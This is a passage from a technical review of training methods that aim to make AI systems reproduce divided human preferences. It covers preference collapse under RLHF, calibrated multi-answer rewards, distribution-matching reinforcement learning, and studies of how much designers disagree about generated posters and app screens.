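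A developer can score each output by the average of its rewards, a decile of them or Dorka's formula, and then train as usual. This approach doesn't suit proportional sampling, because proportionality is a property of the system's whole range of outputs, and the usual training tends to narrow that range.

### How training narrows the range

When $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for leaving the starting model, is small, training turns a narrow majority into a wide one. Suppose the starting model produces two posters equally often, and the reward model has correctly learned that a share $p$ of people prefer the first. The trained model then produces them in the ratio

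$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is why a 60–40 preference gives a 60–40 output at $\beta = 1$ but a 98–2 output at $\beta = 0.1$, where the ratio of 1.5 becomes $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Even a 51–49 preference becomes 60–40 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98–2 at $\beta = 0.01$, and without a penalty the system would produce only the preferred output.

A strong penalty causes a different distortion, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The starting model rarely gives two outputs equal probability. If it produces A 10% of the time and B 90%, and people prefer A by 60–40, the trained model at $\beta = 1$ produces A only 14% of the time. If the starting model almost never gives one of the answers, the trained model almost never gives it either, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. When they drew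 two answers to the same prompt from a language model, its relative probabilities for the two were mostly close to 0 or 1, so the condition for collapse is common. One likely reason is length, since every extra word lowers the probability of a text. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family does not remove the bias.

Training can collapse a model onto one answer even when the objective does not call for it. In *LAD* (Li and Li, 2026), a simple learner chose among 50 options whose rewards had three separate peaks. When trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, it ended up choosing a single option almost every time, although the penalty had been set so that the ideal solution covered all three peaks. LAD instead trains the model to match a target distribution, with an update that stops raising an answer's probability once that probability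 is high enough. The learner trained this way recovered all three peaks. On six mathematics benchmarks, LAD averaged 40.1%, compared with 37.3% for GRPO. A program can check the answers on these benchmarks, so the results show that variety can help a system find correct solutions, but they do not test whether it can reproduce divided human preferences.

### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues propose to fix the bias by changing the objective. Instead of a penalty for leaving the starting model, training adds a bonus for variety:

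$$\max_\pi \; E_{a \sim \pi}\left[\, r(a) - \log \pi(a) \,\right]$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the system produces output $a$. The second term is large for unlikely outputs, which stops the system from putting everything on the winner. The best solution is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{\sum_b e^{r(b)}}$$

For two posters with a score gap of 0.41, this gives a 60–40 split, whatever the starting model did. The bonus's weight must be exactly 1, because any other weight would again raise the ratio to a power other than 1. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other bonus that depends only on an output's probability has this property, except those that differ by terms that do not change the solution.

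With more than two outputs, it is less clear what the system is matching. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores of the three posters are 0.27, −0.27 and 0, so preference matching produces A 43% of the time, B 25% and C 33%. These shares would be the population's first choices if the Bradley–Terry model, extended to several options, described people correctly, but they differ from the actual first choices and don't follow from how much people value each poster. Near-duplicates cause a related problem. If the options are B and two almost identical versions of A, each of which beats B by 60–40, preference matching produces one of the versions of A 75% of the time, though only 60% of people prefer that design. An image generator can produce countless near-duplicates of any picture, so the share of each style would depend partly on how many variations that style allows.

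The same problem is worse for text, because nearly all possible strings of words are nonsense and the bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over them. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small language model this way, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. They therefore apply the bonus only to text that is reasonably likely under the starting model, and keep the usual penalty for the rest.

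This version worked better. The measure was the KL divergence between the system's relative probabilities for two answers to the same prompt and the reward model's preferences between them. On Llama 2 7B it fell 29%, from 2.23 with standard training to 1.57, and on the smaller model it fell 41%. However, perplexity on Llama 2 rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and the answers became more than twice as long. A divergence of 1.57 is still large. A system would score about that if it always gave an answer to which the reward model assigned only a 21% chance. The target was the reward model's preferences, not new human votes, so any error in the reward model would carry over. Preference matching is a sound correction in theory, but the system in this experiment was still far from proportional.

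### What training on a spread has gained

In the most direct comparison, Dorka trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using the same quantile reward model. One version trained on the mean of the predicted distribution and the other on the risk-averse formula. The risk-averse version had higher scores from the 5th to the 25th percentile and about the same mean score. But the reward model used in training also did the scoring, and a system can learn to score well on its reward model without giving answers that people like. The experiment shows that a policy can respond to the predicted spread. Showing that fewer people dislike the answers would require collecting several new human ratings of each version's output and comparing the lower tails.

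*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses similar mathematics for a different kind of spread. Its distribution reflects how often raters have compared a sequence of actions, starting wide and narrowing as they make more comparisons. The method then combines the distributional Bellman equation with CVaR, so that the agent avoids behaviour that raters have seldom judged. In an illustrative maze, the agent takes a longer path that raters have compared often over a shorter one they have compared rarely. Xu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in mazes and robot control, especially in the worst cases, and some benefit for language models.

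This is a good way to handle scarce data, but it would not protect a minority. Starting from a uniform prior, an option that wins 2 of 4 votes gets an estimated win rate with a standard deviation of 0.19. After 500 wins in 1,000 votes, the standard deviation is only 0.016, so the method would treat the option as safe even though voters are evenly split on it.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes *risk-averse RLHF* as maximising the average reward over the tail, meaning the worst fraction of the system's responses. Because the tail is made up of responses rather than people, it can exclude an answer that half the population loves and half detests, since that answer can have a middling score.

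In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) apply the idea to several criteria at once. They train systems to answer medical and scientific questions using as many as 17 separate rewards. A simple average would let a correct answer make up for a dangerous omission, so they use a soft minimum, which behaves roughly like the average minus a penalty for variance between the rewards. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, their largest model averaged 0.254 over five training runs, compared with 0.207 for a method without the penalty. A developer could use the same formula with raters in place of criteria, but the result may not carry over, because a good medical answer can satisfy all 17 criteria, while there may be no poster that satisfies both people who want ornament and people who hate it.

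Where tastes conflict in that way, training a separate policy for each taste can work better than any rule for training a shared one. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) tested this on simulated robots whose users wanted different things. A policy trained on a single reward model did poorly on average across users, though for one user it did about as well as policies trained on inferred individual rewards. The individual policies did better on average, even when the method had no rater identifiers. The gain may be smaller for human taste, because simulated control tasks have precise rewards. The approach also still requires some information about who the user is.

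## Training a language model to give several answers with probabilities

A developer can train one language model to write several answers in a single response, each with a probability, instead of training a separate policy for each taste. Puri and colleagues do this for questions that have correct answers, and their probabilities are the chance that each answer is correct, not the share of people who hold it. The same reward could in principle train a model to predict how a population divides, but this is an inference from their formulas that their experiments do not test.

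### Rewarding an accurate confidence

If a question has a reference answer, developers usually give a reward of 1 when the model's answer matches it and 0 otherwise. Training with this kind of reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a confident error gets the same reward as a hesitant one, so the training does not encourage the model to express doubt.

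Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a second part to the reward. The model writes an answer and then a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The subtracted part is the Brier score. For an answer that has a probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward is

$$
\begin{aligned}
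E[R] &= p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) \\
&= p^2 - (q-p)^2
\end{aligned}
$$

The average reward is therefore highest when $q = p$. It then equals $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, and 0.40 if it states 100%.

The log score would not work here, although it is also a proper scoring rule. With the log score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average. An absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model would gain by writing nonsense whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that the scoring rule has to be bounded to rule this out. Rewarding calibration alone has the same flaw, because a model can be perfectly calibrated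 by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

The researchers tested the reward on HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs in two-thirds of the examples, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only for correctness got 63.0% of the answers right, with an expected calibration error of 0.37, about what it would be if the model claimed near-certainty every time. With the new reward, the error fell to 0.03 and accuracy was 62.1%. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, since asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced the error only to 0.34.

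The improvement carried over to six other datasets, where the calibration error was 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 without it, though 0.21 is still large. The researchers also asked the model the same question repeatedly and added up its confidences in competing answers. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 1, as they should be when only one answer can be right. On other datasets they exceeded 1, so the model was too confident in answers that contradict each other. The model cannot prevent this when it generates each response without seeing the others.

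### Several answers in one response

Puri and colleagues ask the model to reason once and then list $K$ answers. Let $c_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is among the reference answers and 0 if it is not. The correctness reward becomes the number of correct answers in the list:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i$$

In the calibrated version, the model gives each answer its own probability $q_i$, and the reward subtracts the average Brier score:

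$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - c_i)^2$$

When $K = 1$, this is the same as the earlier reward. A response that repeats an answer gets no reward, because otherwise a model could list its best answer three times and be rewarded three times. If a question has only one correct answer, a response whose probabilities add up to more than 1 loses the part of the reward for following the format. If several answers can be correct at once, as with a list of plausible diagnoses, the total may exceed 1.

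The best list follows from the same algebra as before. If answer $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of being correct and the model states it accurately, the answer contributes

$$p_i - \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{K} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{K}$$

This rises with $p_i$, so the model's reward is highest when it lists the $K$ answers most likely to be correct, each with its true probability.

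### Results on diagnosis, trivia and code

In their experiments, Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to list three answers. Each case in the medical dataset, DDXPlus, describes a patient's symptoms and history and gives a set of plausible diagnoses. The trivia questions came from HotpotQA, and each was missing at least one paragraph needed to answer it. The coding tasks, from the MBPP benchmark, ask for short Python programs that must pass a set of tests. For comparison, they also trained a model to give one answer and sampled it three times.

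| Trained for correctness only | First answer correct | Coverage | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, one answer | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1,191 |
| Diagnosis, three answers | 0.42 | 0.79 | 677 |
| Trivia, one answer | 0.19 | 0.17 | 1,466 |
| Trivia, three answers | 0.19 | 0.27 | 544 |
| Coding, one answer | 0.29 | 0.98 | 512 |
| Coding, three answers | 0.49 | 1.35 | 235 |

The models that also stated probabilities showed a similar pattern. On diagnosis, first-answer accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.43 while coverage rose from 0.65 to 0.77. On coding, first-answer accuracy rose from 0.27 to 0.48.

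The coverage figures are hard to interpret. The paper defines coverage as the share of listed answers that are correct, but the coding figures exceed 1, so they must be the number of correct programs out of three. The diagnosis figures are hard to reconcile with the first column. If 79% of the listed diagnoses were correct but only 42% of the first ones, the other two would have to be correct about 98% of the time, so the two columns probably use different tests of correctness. For trivia, a set of three samples must contain the right answer at least as often as a single sample is right. The 0.17 is therefore probably the share of samples that are correct, whereas the 0.27 appears to be the share of lists that contain the answer, so the true gain on trivia may be smaller than it appears in the table.

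To separate the effect of training from the effect of asking for a list, the researchers also asked the single-answer model for three diagnoses. Its first-answer accuracy was also 0.42, its coverage was 0.67, and it used 695 tokens. The loss of accuracy and nearly all the savings in tokens thus came with the list format, while multi-answer training raised coverage from 0.67 to 0.79. Training had a larger effect on coding, where the single-answer model used 695 tokens for its list and got 35% of its first programs right. But the coding baseline was weak, since the single-answer model got 29% right when it gave one answer, while even the untrained model got 34% right when asked for a list.

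The lists were also more varied. Averaged across 5,000 patients, ten lists of three contained about eight different diagnoses, while thirty separate answers from the single-answer model contained about four. On coding, two programs count as different if their syntax differs, which is a weak test of variety. In the paper's example, two of the three programs turn both numbers into text and compare the lengths, and one just takes more steps. A developer who wanted distinct posters would have a harder version of this problem.

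Increasing the list length $K$ from 2 to 5 roughly doubled the number of correct diagnoses per list, but the share of listed diagnoses that were correct fell from 0.78 to 0.62.

### How good the probabilities were

| Calibration error | First answer, one-answer training | First answer, three-answer training | All three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, correctness only | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
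| Diagnosis, with calibration reward | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Trivia, correctness only | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Trivia, with calibration reward | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Coding, correctness only | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Coding, with calibration reward | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The calibration reward worked very well on diagnosis. It helped on coding, but an error of 0.33 is too large for the probabilities to be very useful. On trivia, the model that listed three answers was much worse calibrated about its first answer than the model that gave only one.

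Puri and colleagues traced the trivia result to the model's strong tendency to make its probabilities add up to 1. The right answer was on the list for fewer than 30% of questions, so the total should usually have been far below 1. The rule allows a lower total and the reward favours it, but training did not overcome the tendency. This matters for opinion questions too, because only the unassigned probability accounts for answers missing from the list.

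### From correct answers to popular ones

Suppose a developer draws one person at random for each prompt and treats that person's preferred answer as the correct one. An answer's probability of being correct is then the share of people who prefer it, so the algebra above still applies. The model's expected reward is highest when it lists the $K$ most popular answers with their true shares. One person per prompt gives a noisy but unbiased signal, as with any use of the Brier score on single votes. If several people have answered the same prompt, the developer can reduce the noise by replacing $c_i$ with the observed share.

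For example, suppose four answers have shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and $K = 3$. The best response lists the first three as 50%, 30% and 15%, and earns an average reward of 0.75. Replacing the third answer with the fourth would lower this to 0.68. The best response therefore leaves out the smallest group's answer, and more data would not change that, because no other list earns a higher average reward. If the same people make up the 5% on every prompt, the system never lists the answer they prefer.

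A perfectly trained model would at least leave 5% unassigned, which would show that some people want something else. In practice, the model might scale its three probabilities up to 53%, 32% and 16% so that they added up to 1. This would lower its average reward by only about 0.0003, which is tiny compared with the noise from drawing one person at a time. The trivia experiment also suggests that the model would tend to do this at the start of training.

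A larger $K$ includes more groups but makes the output longer. If twenty styles had 5% support each, a list of three would represent only 15% of people, and representing everyone would take a list of twenty. The developer could also add an "anything else" entry and score its probability, but that entry should count only towards calibration. If it could also earn the correctness reward, the model could list three answers that nobody wants, put 100% on "anything else", and get a perfect score.

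The extension requires data on people's first choices, which the pairwise votes in most preference datasets don't provide. It also requires a way to tell whether a listed answer matches the one a person prefers. Matching is easy for a survey question with five options, but for posters the developer would have to offer a fixed set of designs or sort designs into categories.

### A list for choosing from

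First choices ignore the other answers a person would be happy with. The version of the reward for several correct answers could instead treat every answer that the randomly drawn person finds acceptable as correct. Each probability then estimates an approval rate, the share of people who find that answer acceptable, and the rates can add up to more than 1. In the three-poster example, sixty people value A at 6, B at 1 and C at 5, and forty value A at 0, B at 9 and C at 5. If a value of 5 or more counts as acceptable, the approval rates are 60% for A, 40% for B and 100% for C. A list of two would contain C and A, whereas first choices would give A and B.

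Neither reward considers whether the listed answers please different people. If 60% of people approve of two similar minimalist posters and the other 40% approve only of an ornate one, a list of two contains both minimalist posters. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, use a reward that avoids this. Each answer $y$ in a list $S$ gets several scores $r(y)$, such as one for each test that a program must pass. The method draws random weights $w$ for the scores, finds the best answer on the list under those weights, and averages the result over many draws:

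$$R(S) = E_w\left[\max_{y \in S}\; w \cdot r(y)\right]$$

An answer adds to the reward only if it is the best on the list for some weights, so a near-duplicate adds almost nothing. A developer could draw random people instead of random weights. The reward would then be the average value of each person's favourite on the list. For the three posters, a list of A and B would score $0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 9 = 7.2$, compared with 6.6 for B and C and 5.6 for A and C. This reward suits a client who will look at two designs and pick one. If everyone has to see the same poster, C is still best on average. The reward also requires values that can be compared between people, which votes alone do not provide.

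Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared their reward with the plain multi-answer reward on four tasks. In one, a model had to find routes through mazes. No route could collect all the treasure, avoid the lava and reach the exit. Under the plain reward, the routes on a list mostly made the same trade-off. The new reward produced routes whose scores differed about five times as much, and the best of 30 routes scored 0.59, compared with 0.44 under the plain reward. The untrained model did better than both with 30 attempts (0.71), but worse with three. On two of the four tasks, the plain reward produced lists at least as varied as the new reward did.

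The method gave no overall advantage on UltraFeedback, where a reward model scored chatbot answers on five qualities. The five scores rose and fell together, so there were few trade-offs for a list of answers to cover. Scores from people who disagree might behave differently. On competitive programming, the usual training gave better results when the model had only one attempt.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

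Researchers can sample a model repeatedly instead of asking it for a list of answers with probabilities, but assistants usually predict opinion better when they directly state the share of people who would give each answer. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the two approaches on 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans, split into 20 demographic groups. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A single stated distribution was closer to the human answers than 20 role-played respondents in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. The role-played answers varied far less than the human answers, while the stated distributions varied slightly more.

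Role-play can also distort the differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that assistants made groups such as Democrats and Republicans seem about twice as different as they really are. Before assistant training, the same models shrank the differences to about 70% of their true size.

Training a model to reason does not necessarily help it to state a distribution. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested 60 set-ups on three tasks. RLVR-style reasoning made predictions of disagreement worse, whereas asking ordinary assistants to think step by step made them better. Those reasoning models were rewarded for single correct answers, so rewarding accurate distributions might have a different effect. A developer who starts from a reasoning model should still compare it with an ordinary one.

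A model that states a distribution accurately may be unable to follow it. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked a small language model to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 68%. Changing the sampling method cannot fully fix this, because the model's own probabilities are wrong. Liu and colleagues propose blending the stated distribution with the model's own answer probabilities, which describes the model more faithfully but does not change how it answers. The most likely answer in the blend matched the model's own most likely answer 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% before blending, but the total variation distance from human opinion grew from 0.29 to 0.34.

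### Training the samples to match people

Arabi and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to change the model's probabilities. The difficulty is that no single response is right or wrong, since only the mix can match the target. Scoring the whole group of responses does not help either. GRPO, the algorithm they use, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so if all responses share one score, nothing remains to learn from. They therefore give response $i$, with outcome $x_i$, its own reward:

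$$A_i = 2\left(t(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $t(x_i)$ is the target share of that outcome and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the other responses. Suppose the target is 60% poster A and 40% poster B, and the other responses are 80% A. The reward is then −0.4 for another A and +0.4 for a B. On average, the updates reduce the squared distance between the model's distribution and the target, apart from a small bias that shrinks as the group grows. Rewarding only the direction of the error makes rare outcomes too common. With 64 responses per group, an outcome with a target of 0.1% would settle at about 1.1%.

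Training the small model for one to three hours on a single graphics processor removed 80–92% of its avoidable error on new prompts about coloured balls in an urn and about national opinion. It removed 61–72% on prompts about book preferences, a topic not included in the training. These prompts stated the target shares, so they tested whether the model could follow a given distribution, not whether it could predict people's views. In a harder version without the stated shares, training still removed 56–69% of the error. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 2.1 percentage points after training.

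The method assumes a short list of possible outcomes. *MaD-RL* (2026), from Meta, extends the idea to categories of outputs and to other measures of distance. This is closer to what a design system needs, because a developer could set target shares for minimalist and ornate posters without listing every possible poster. For numerical ratings, *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) treats several sampled numbers as one forecast and scores it with the continuous ranked probability score. Each number's reward is the amount by which the forecast gets worse without it. A number far from the actual outcome can therefore earn a positive reward if it improves the forecast's spread. If the outcome were a random person's rating, this would train the samples towards the distribution of people's ratings.

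A developer with enough human answers can train the model without reinforcement learning. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compiles more than 90 tasks, including surveys, individual preferences and random draws. Each training text describes a task and then lists many answers in random order, and the model learns to predict the answers. It predicts the first answer from the description alone, so it minimises its loss by giving each possible answer a probability equal to its true frequency. Predicting the later answers teaches it to adjust to a particular person or source.

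The Spectrum Tuning paper reports tests of three families of models on seven datasets that were not used in training, mostly of human answers. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true distribution was 0.228 for ordinary assistants, 0.083 for the same models before assistant training, and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. Most of the advantage over assistants therefore came from starting with a model without assistant training. Spectrum Tuning did better than the starting models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one.

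The tuned models also gave more varied answers. On 22 tasks with many valid answers, 100 samples from an assistant contained 5 to 24 different valid answers on average, depending on the model family, while 100 samples from a tuned model contained 32 to 41. But the tuned models did worse than assistants on general capability tests and often failed to follow detailed instructions such as a word limit.

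The training target matters as much as the data. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) describes models trained to predict individual answers to the World Values Survey. Training raised their accuracy by 8 to 15 percentage points but reduced the spread of their answers. The most accurate model got 57.9% of answers right, but its answers had only half the spread of the human ones. Always choosing each question's most common answer would have got 52.6% right. A developer who selects models by accuracy will therefore tend to choose ones that underrepresent minorities.

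Training on observed shares avoids that problem but can fail when the sample is small. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) fits the model's option probabilities to survey shares using the KL divergence in the direction that divides the model's probability by the observed share. The loss is therefore infinite if the model gives any probability to an option that nobody in the sample chose. A group that makes up 5% of the population is missing from a sample of ten people about 60% of the time, so a developer with few respondents would have to smooth the shares first.

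### A list compared with repeated samples

In the earlier example, four answers have shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. A perfect list of three answers includes the preferred answer of 95% of people. Three samples from a model that matches these shares exactly include the preferred answer of only 70% of people on average, because popular answers repeat. But the list always leaves out the smallest group's answer, which has a 14% chance of appearing in three samples, a 64% chance in 20 and a 95% chance in 59.

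The list is better if a client wants a few distinct alternatives and an estimate of how popular each one is. Sampling is better for simulating many respondents or for making small groups' answers appear in proportion over time. To combine the two, the model can list answers with probabilities, and an ordinary program can pick one at random in those proportions. This avoids the model's weakness at random choice, but it reproduces any error in the stated probabilities, and the program can never pick an answer missing from the list.

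## What designers agree and disagree about

Before training a design system on the spread of opinion, a developer should find out how much designers disagree, and about what. Checkable criteria, such as whether the requested text appears, can be settled by a rule, a test or a shared standard. Taste criteria, such as mood or colour harmony, are those on which competent judges may differ without any of them being mistaken. If designers disagreed only about taste, a developer could enforce the checkable criteria and model the spread of opinion for the rest. Three recent studies asked several designers to judge the same outputs, so their results can show how far disagreement is limited to taste.

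### Twenty people judge the same screens

For *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, produce four versions of a mobile app screen from each of 100 written descriptions. This gave six pairs per description, or 600 in total, and all 20 participants judged every pair. Participants could rate one screen "better" or "much better" than the other, but could not declare a tie.

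Two participants agreed on the better screen 62.4% of the time on average. Coin flips would agree 50% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.376}{0.5} = 0.248$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means people disagree more than chance would predict.

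An alpha of 0.25 is low, but the participants shared some preferences. They split 10–10 or 11–9 on 106 of the 600 pairs (18%). Twenty people choosing at random would split that evenly on about 50% of pairs.

Agreement varied with the type of screen. It was highest for forms, at 72%, but only 54–57% for login screens, camera screens, media players and pages of terms and conditions. Peng and colleagues suggest that structured layouts with one obvious action lead to clearer judgments. That fits forms and search pages, but a login screen also has one obvious action. The 100 descriptions were spread over 20 types, so each figure comes from only about five, and the order of the types is uncertain.

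"Much better" meant very different things to different participants. One used the two strong options for 0.2% of pairs and another for 94%. Strong choices still matched the majority more often than weak ones (77.7% of the time versus 66.9%), according to a reanalysis of the same judgements in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026).

The first paper describes the participants as professional designers with at least a year of experience in interface design, but the second says they ranged from university students who had completed an introductory course to people with design-related jobs. Some of the disagreement among participants may therefore reflect differences in experience. The first paper also reports that the work took about 90 minutes, or nine seconds per pair, while the second reports 2.5 to 4 hours.

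Thirteen participants returned to explain their choices on the 106 most evenly split pairs. On a screen offering a paid upgrade, half the panel had preferred a light theme and half a dark one. On a screen for a Bible app, half had liked the decorative imagery and half had wanted a plainer layout. Participants kept 92.7% of their earlier choices, but they could see those choices, so this does not measure how often they would make the same choice without a reminder.

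### Nine criteria for graphic design

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked designers about separate qualities instead of overall preference. Four image generators each produced a design for briefs such as posters, flyers, logos and invitations. Two groups of five professional designers compared the results. The Aesthetics group worked from briefs that described a style, and the Descriptions group worked from briefs that described a layout and its contents. Each criterion had its own 80 briefs. For each brief, a designer compared all six pairs of images, and the researchers turned the answers into a ranking of the four images.

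They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. For two designers who each rank four images,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{6}$$

A tau of 0.10 means the two agree on 55% of pairs. The last column gives the number of majority cycles, in which a panel's majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

| Criterion | Mean tau | Two designers agree | Briefs with a cycle, of 80 |
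|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics: overall preference | 0.159 | 58% | 12 |
| Aesthetics: mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% | 10 |
| Aesthetics: visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 56% | 7 |
| Aesthetics: colour harmony | 0.103 | 55% | 11 |
| Aesthetics: typographic craft | 0.119 | 56% | 6 |
| Descriptions: overall preference | 0.163 | 58% | 12 |
| Descriptions: colour accuracy | 0.144 | 57% | 9 |
| Descriptions: spatial accuracy | 0.182 | 59% | 12 |
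| Descriptions: correct text | 0.224 | 61% | 5 |

The contrast is clearest for typography, where designers agreed about twice as much, by tau, on whether an image contained the right words as on whether the lettering was well chosen and well spaced. Members of the two groups agreed among themselves almost equally on overall preference, so the Descriptions group is unlikely to have simply contained more like-minded people.

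Designers did not consistently agree more about checkable criteria than about matters of taste. For example, they agreed no more about whether an image used the requested colours than about its mood. With 80 briefs, each tau varies by about 0.02 by chance, so the small gaps in the table are weak evidence of real differences. The gap between colour harmony and correct text is much too large to be due to chance.

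Agreement of 61% is also surprisingly low for something as easy to check as spelling. The forced choice may be part of the reason, since designers have to pick one image even when both contain the right words, and they may break the tie differently.

Designers can also disagree about how serious a fault is. In the two overall-preference tasks, they marked each image as having no hallucination, a minor one or a major one (content unrelated to the brief). Agreement (alpha) was 0.14 in one group and 0.17 in the other, slightly below the 0.19 for rankings on the same tasks. Most disagreements were between "none" and "minor", but the share of images marked as having major hallucinations also ranged from 3% to 26% across designers. Low agreement alone therefore does not show that a criterion is a matter of taste.

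For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew samples of the same size from other datasets. Mean tau was 0.14 for people ranking sushi, 0.22 for films and 0.30 for photo-style images from four strong generators. The average over the nine design criteria was 0.15, close to the value for sushi and half the value for photo-style images. A reward model that predicts preferences well for photo-style images may therefore predict them poorly for posters.

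### Three stages of creative work

Taste might also matter more at some stages of a project than at others. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) followed work through ideation, mockup and refinement, where the last stage asks for small corrections to a nearly finished design. It covered landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos, with four AI models competing in each. Twenty-eight professional evaluators, about five for each kind of work, compared outputs in pairs, rated them from 1 to 5 for adherence to the prompt, usability and visual appeal, and explained their judgements.

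For one advertising image, usability ratings ranged from 2 to 5 and visual appeal ratings from 1 to 4. One evaluator found the image "editorial and stylish" and another thought it looked cheap. The three scales also measured different things. In the refinement stage for advertising images, two generators scored almost the same on adherence (4.00 and 4.03) but differed on visual appeal (3.90 and 2.97).

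Hopkins and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more about adherence than about visual appeal, as they had predicted. This is plausible and fits the typography result in *TASTE*. However, their tables break agreement down by model and stage, not by rating scale, so the size of the difference can't be read from them.

From ideation to refinement, evaluators came to agree more about advertising images and less about landing pages. Kendall's W measures this agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages about 0.2 when five people rank at random. For advertising images, it rose from 0.35 in ideation to 0.44 in mockup and 0.55 in refinement, while evaluators increasingly commented on typography. For landing pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.29 and then recovered slightly to 0.33. By the refinement stage, all four models produced acceptable landing pages, and evaluators more often gave personal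 preference as their reason. Evaluators may rank by taste once every option is good enough. But people who see little difference between the options would also disagree more, and a statistical test found no detectable difference between the four models' landing pages at that stage.

The panels are too small to support detailed conclusions. Hopkins and colleagues calculate 60 alpha values, one for each model at each stage in each kind of work. They range from −0.13 to 0.77, with a median of about 0.14, and 12 are negative. Some values may be low because a model's designs are all about equally good. In that case, most of the variation in ratings comes from the raters, and alpha is close to zero even when the ratings are similar. In advertising images, the average alpha fell from 0.25 at ideation to 0.06 at mockup while W rose, so even the clearest trend depends on the measure.

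The ranking of models also depends on the measure. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that no model led all three stages in any kind of work. By head-to-head wins, Gemini 3 Image led brand images in only the last two stages. But it led them in all three stages in one of their tables, which apparently gives each model's share of first places, as the shares add up to 100% across the four models.

The study's authors all work at Contra, a network of independent creative professionals that supplied the evaluators. Contra has a commercial interest in the finding that no single score can replace professional judgement. It advertises that it connects creative people with AI teams that are training models to understand taste, and its *Introducing the Creative Arena* promotes a service that gives AI laboratories structured feedback from vetted professionals. Three of *TASTE*'s six authors also work at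 Contra, which recruited the designers for that study too, so the two studies are not independent. Both teams published data that outsiders can check, although the released files for *The Human Creativity Benchmark* contain 3,174 pairwise judgements and the paper reports 5,940.

### Personal models and a shared one

Peng and colleagues argue that the low agreement comes from stable tastes that differ from designer to designer. If they are right, a developer should model individuals or groups. Zhu and colleagues argue that designers share one weak ordering and depart from it more or less at random, in which case one model trained on everyone's vote shares would be enough.

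*DesignPref* bases its case for personal models on how well they predict each person's choices. Peng and colleagues started from UIClip, an existing model that scores screenshots, and trained a separate copy on each participant's 360 training comparisons. On new screens, these personal models predicted 60.2% of their participants' choices, while a single model trained on all 7,200 comparisons from the 20 participants predicted 57.5%. The difference was smaller for GPT-5, which predicted 58.9% when its prompt contained eight of the person's own past choices and 57.6% when it contained the group's average ratings for eight pairs.

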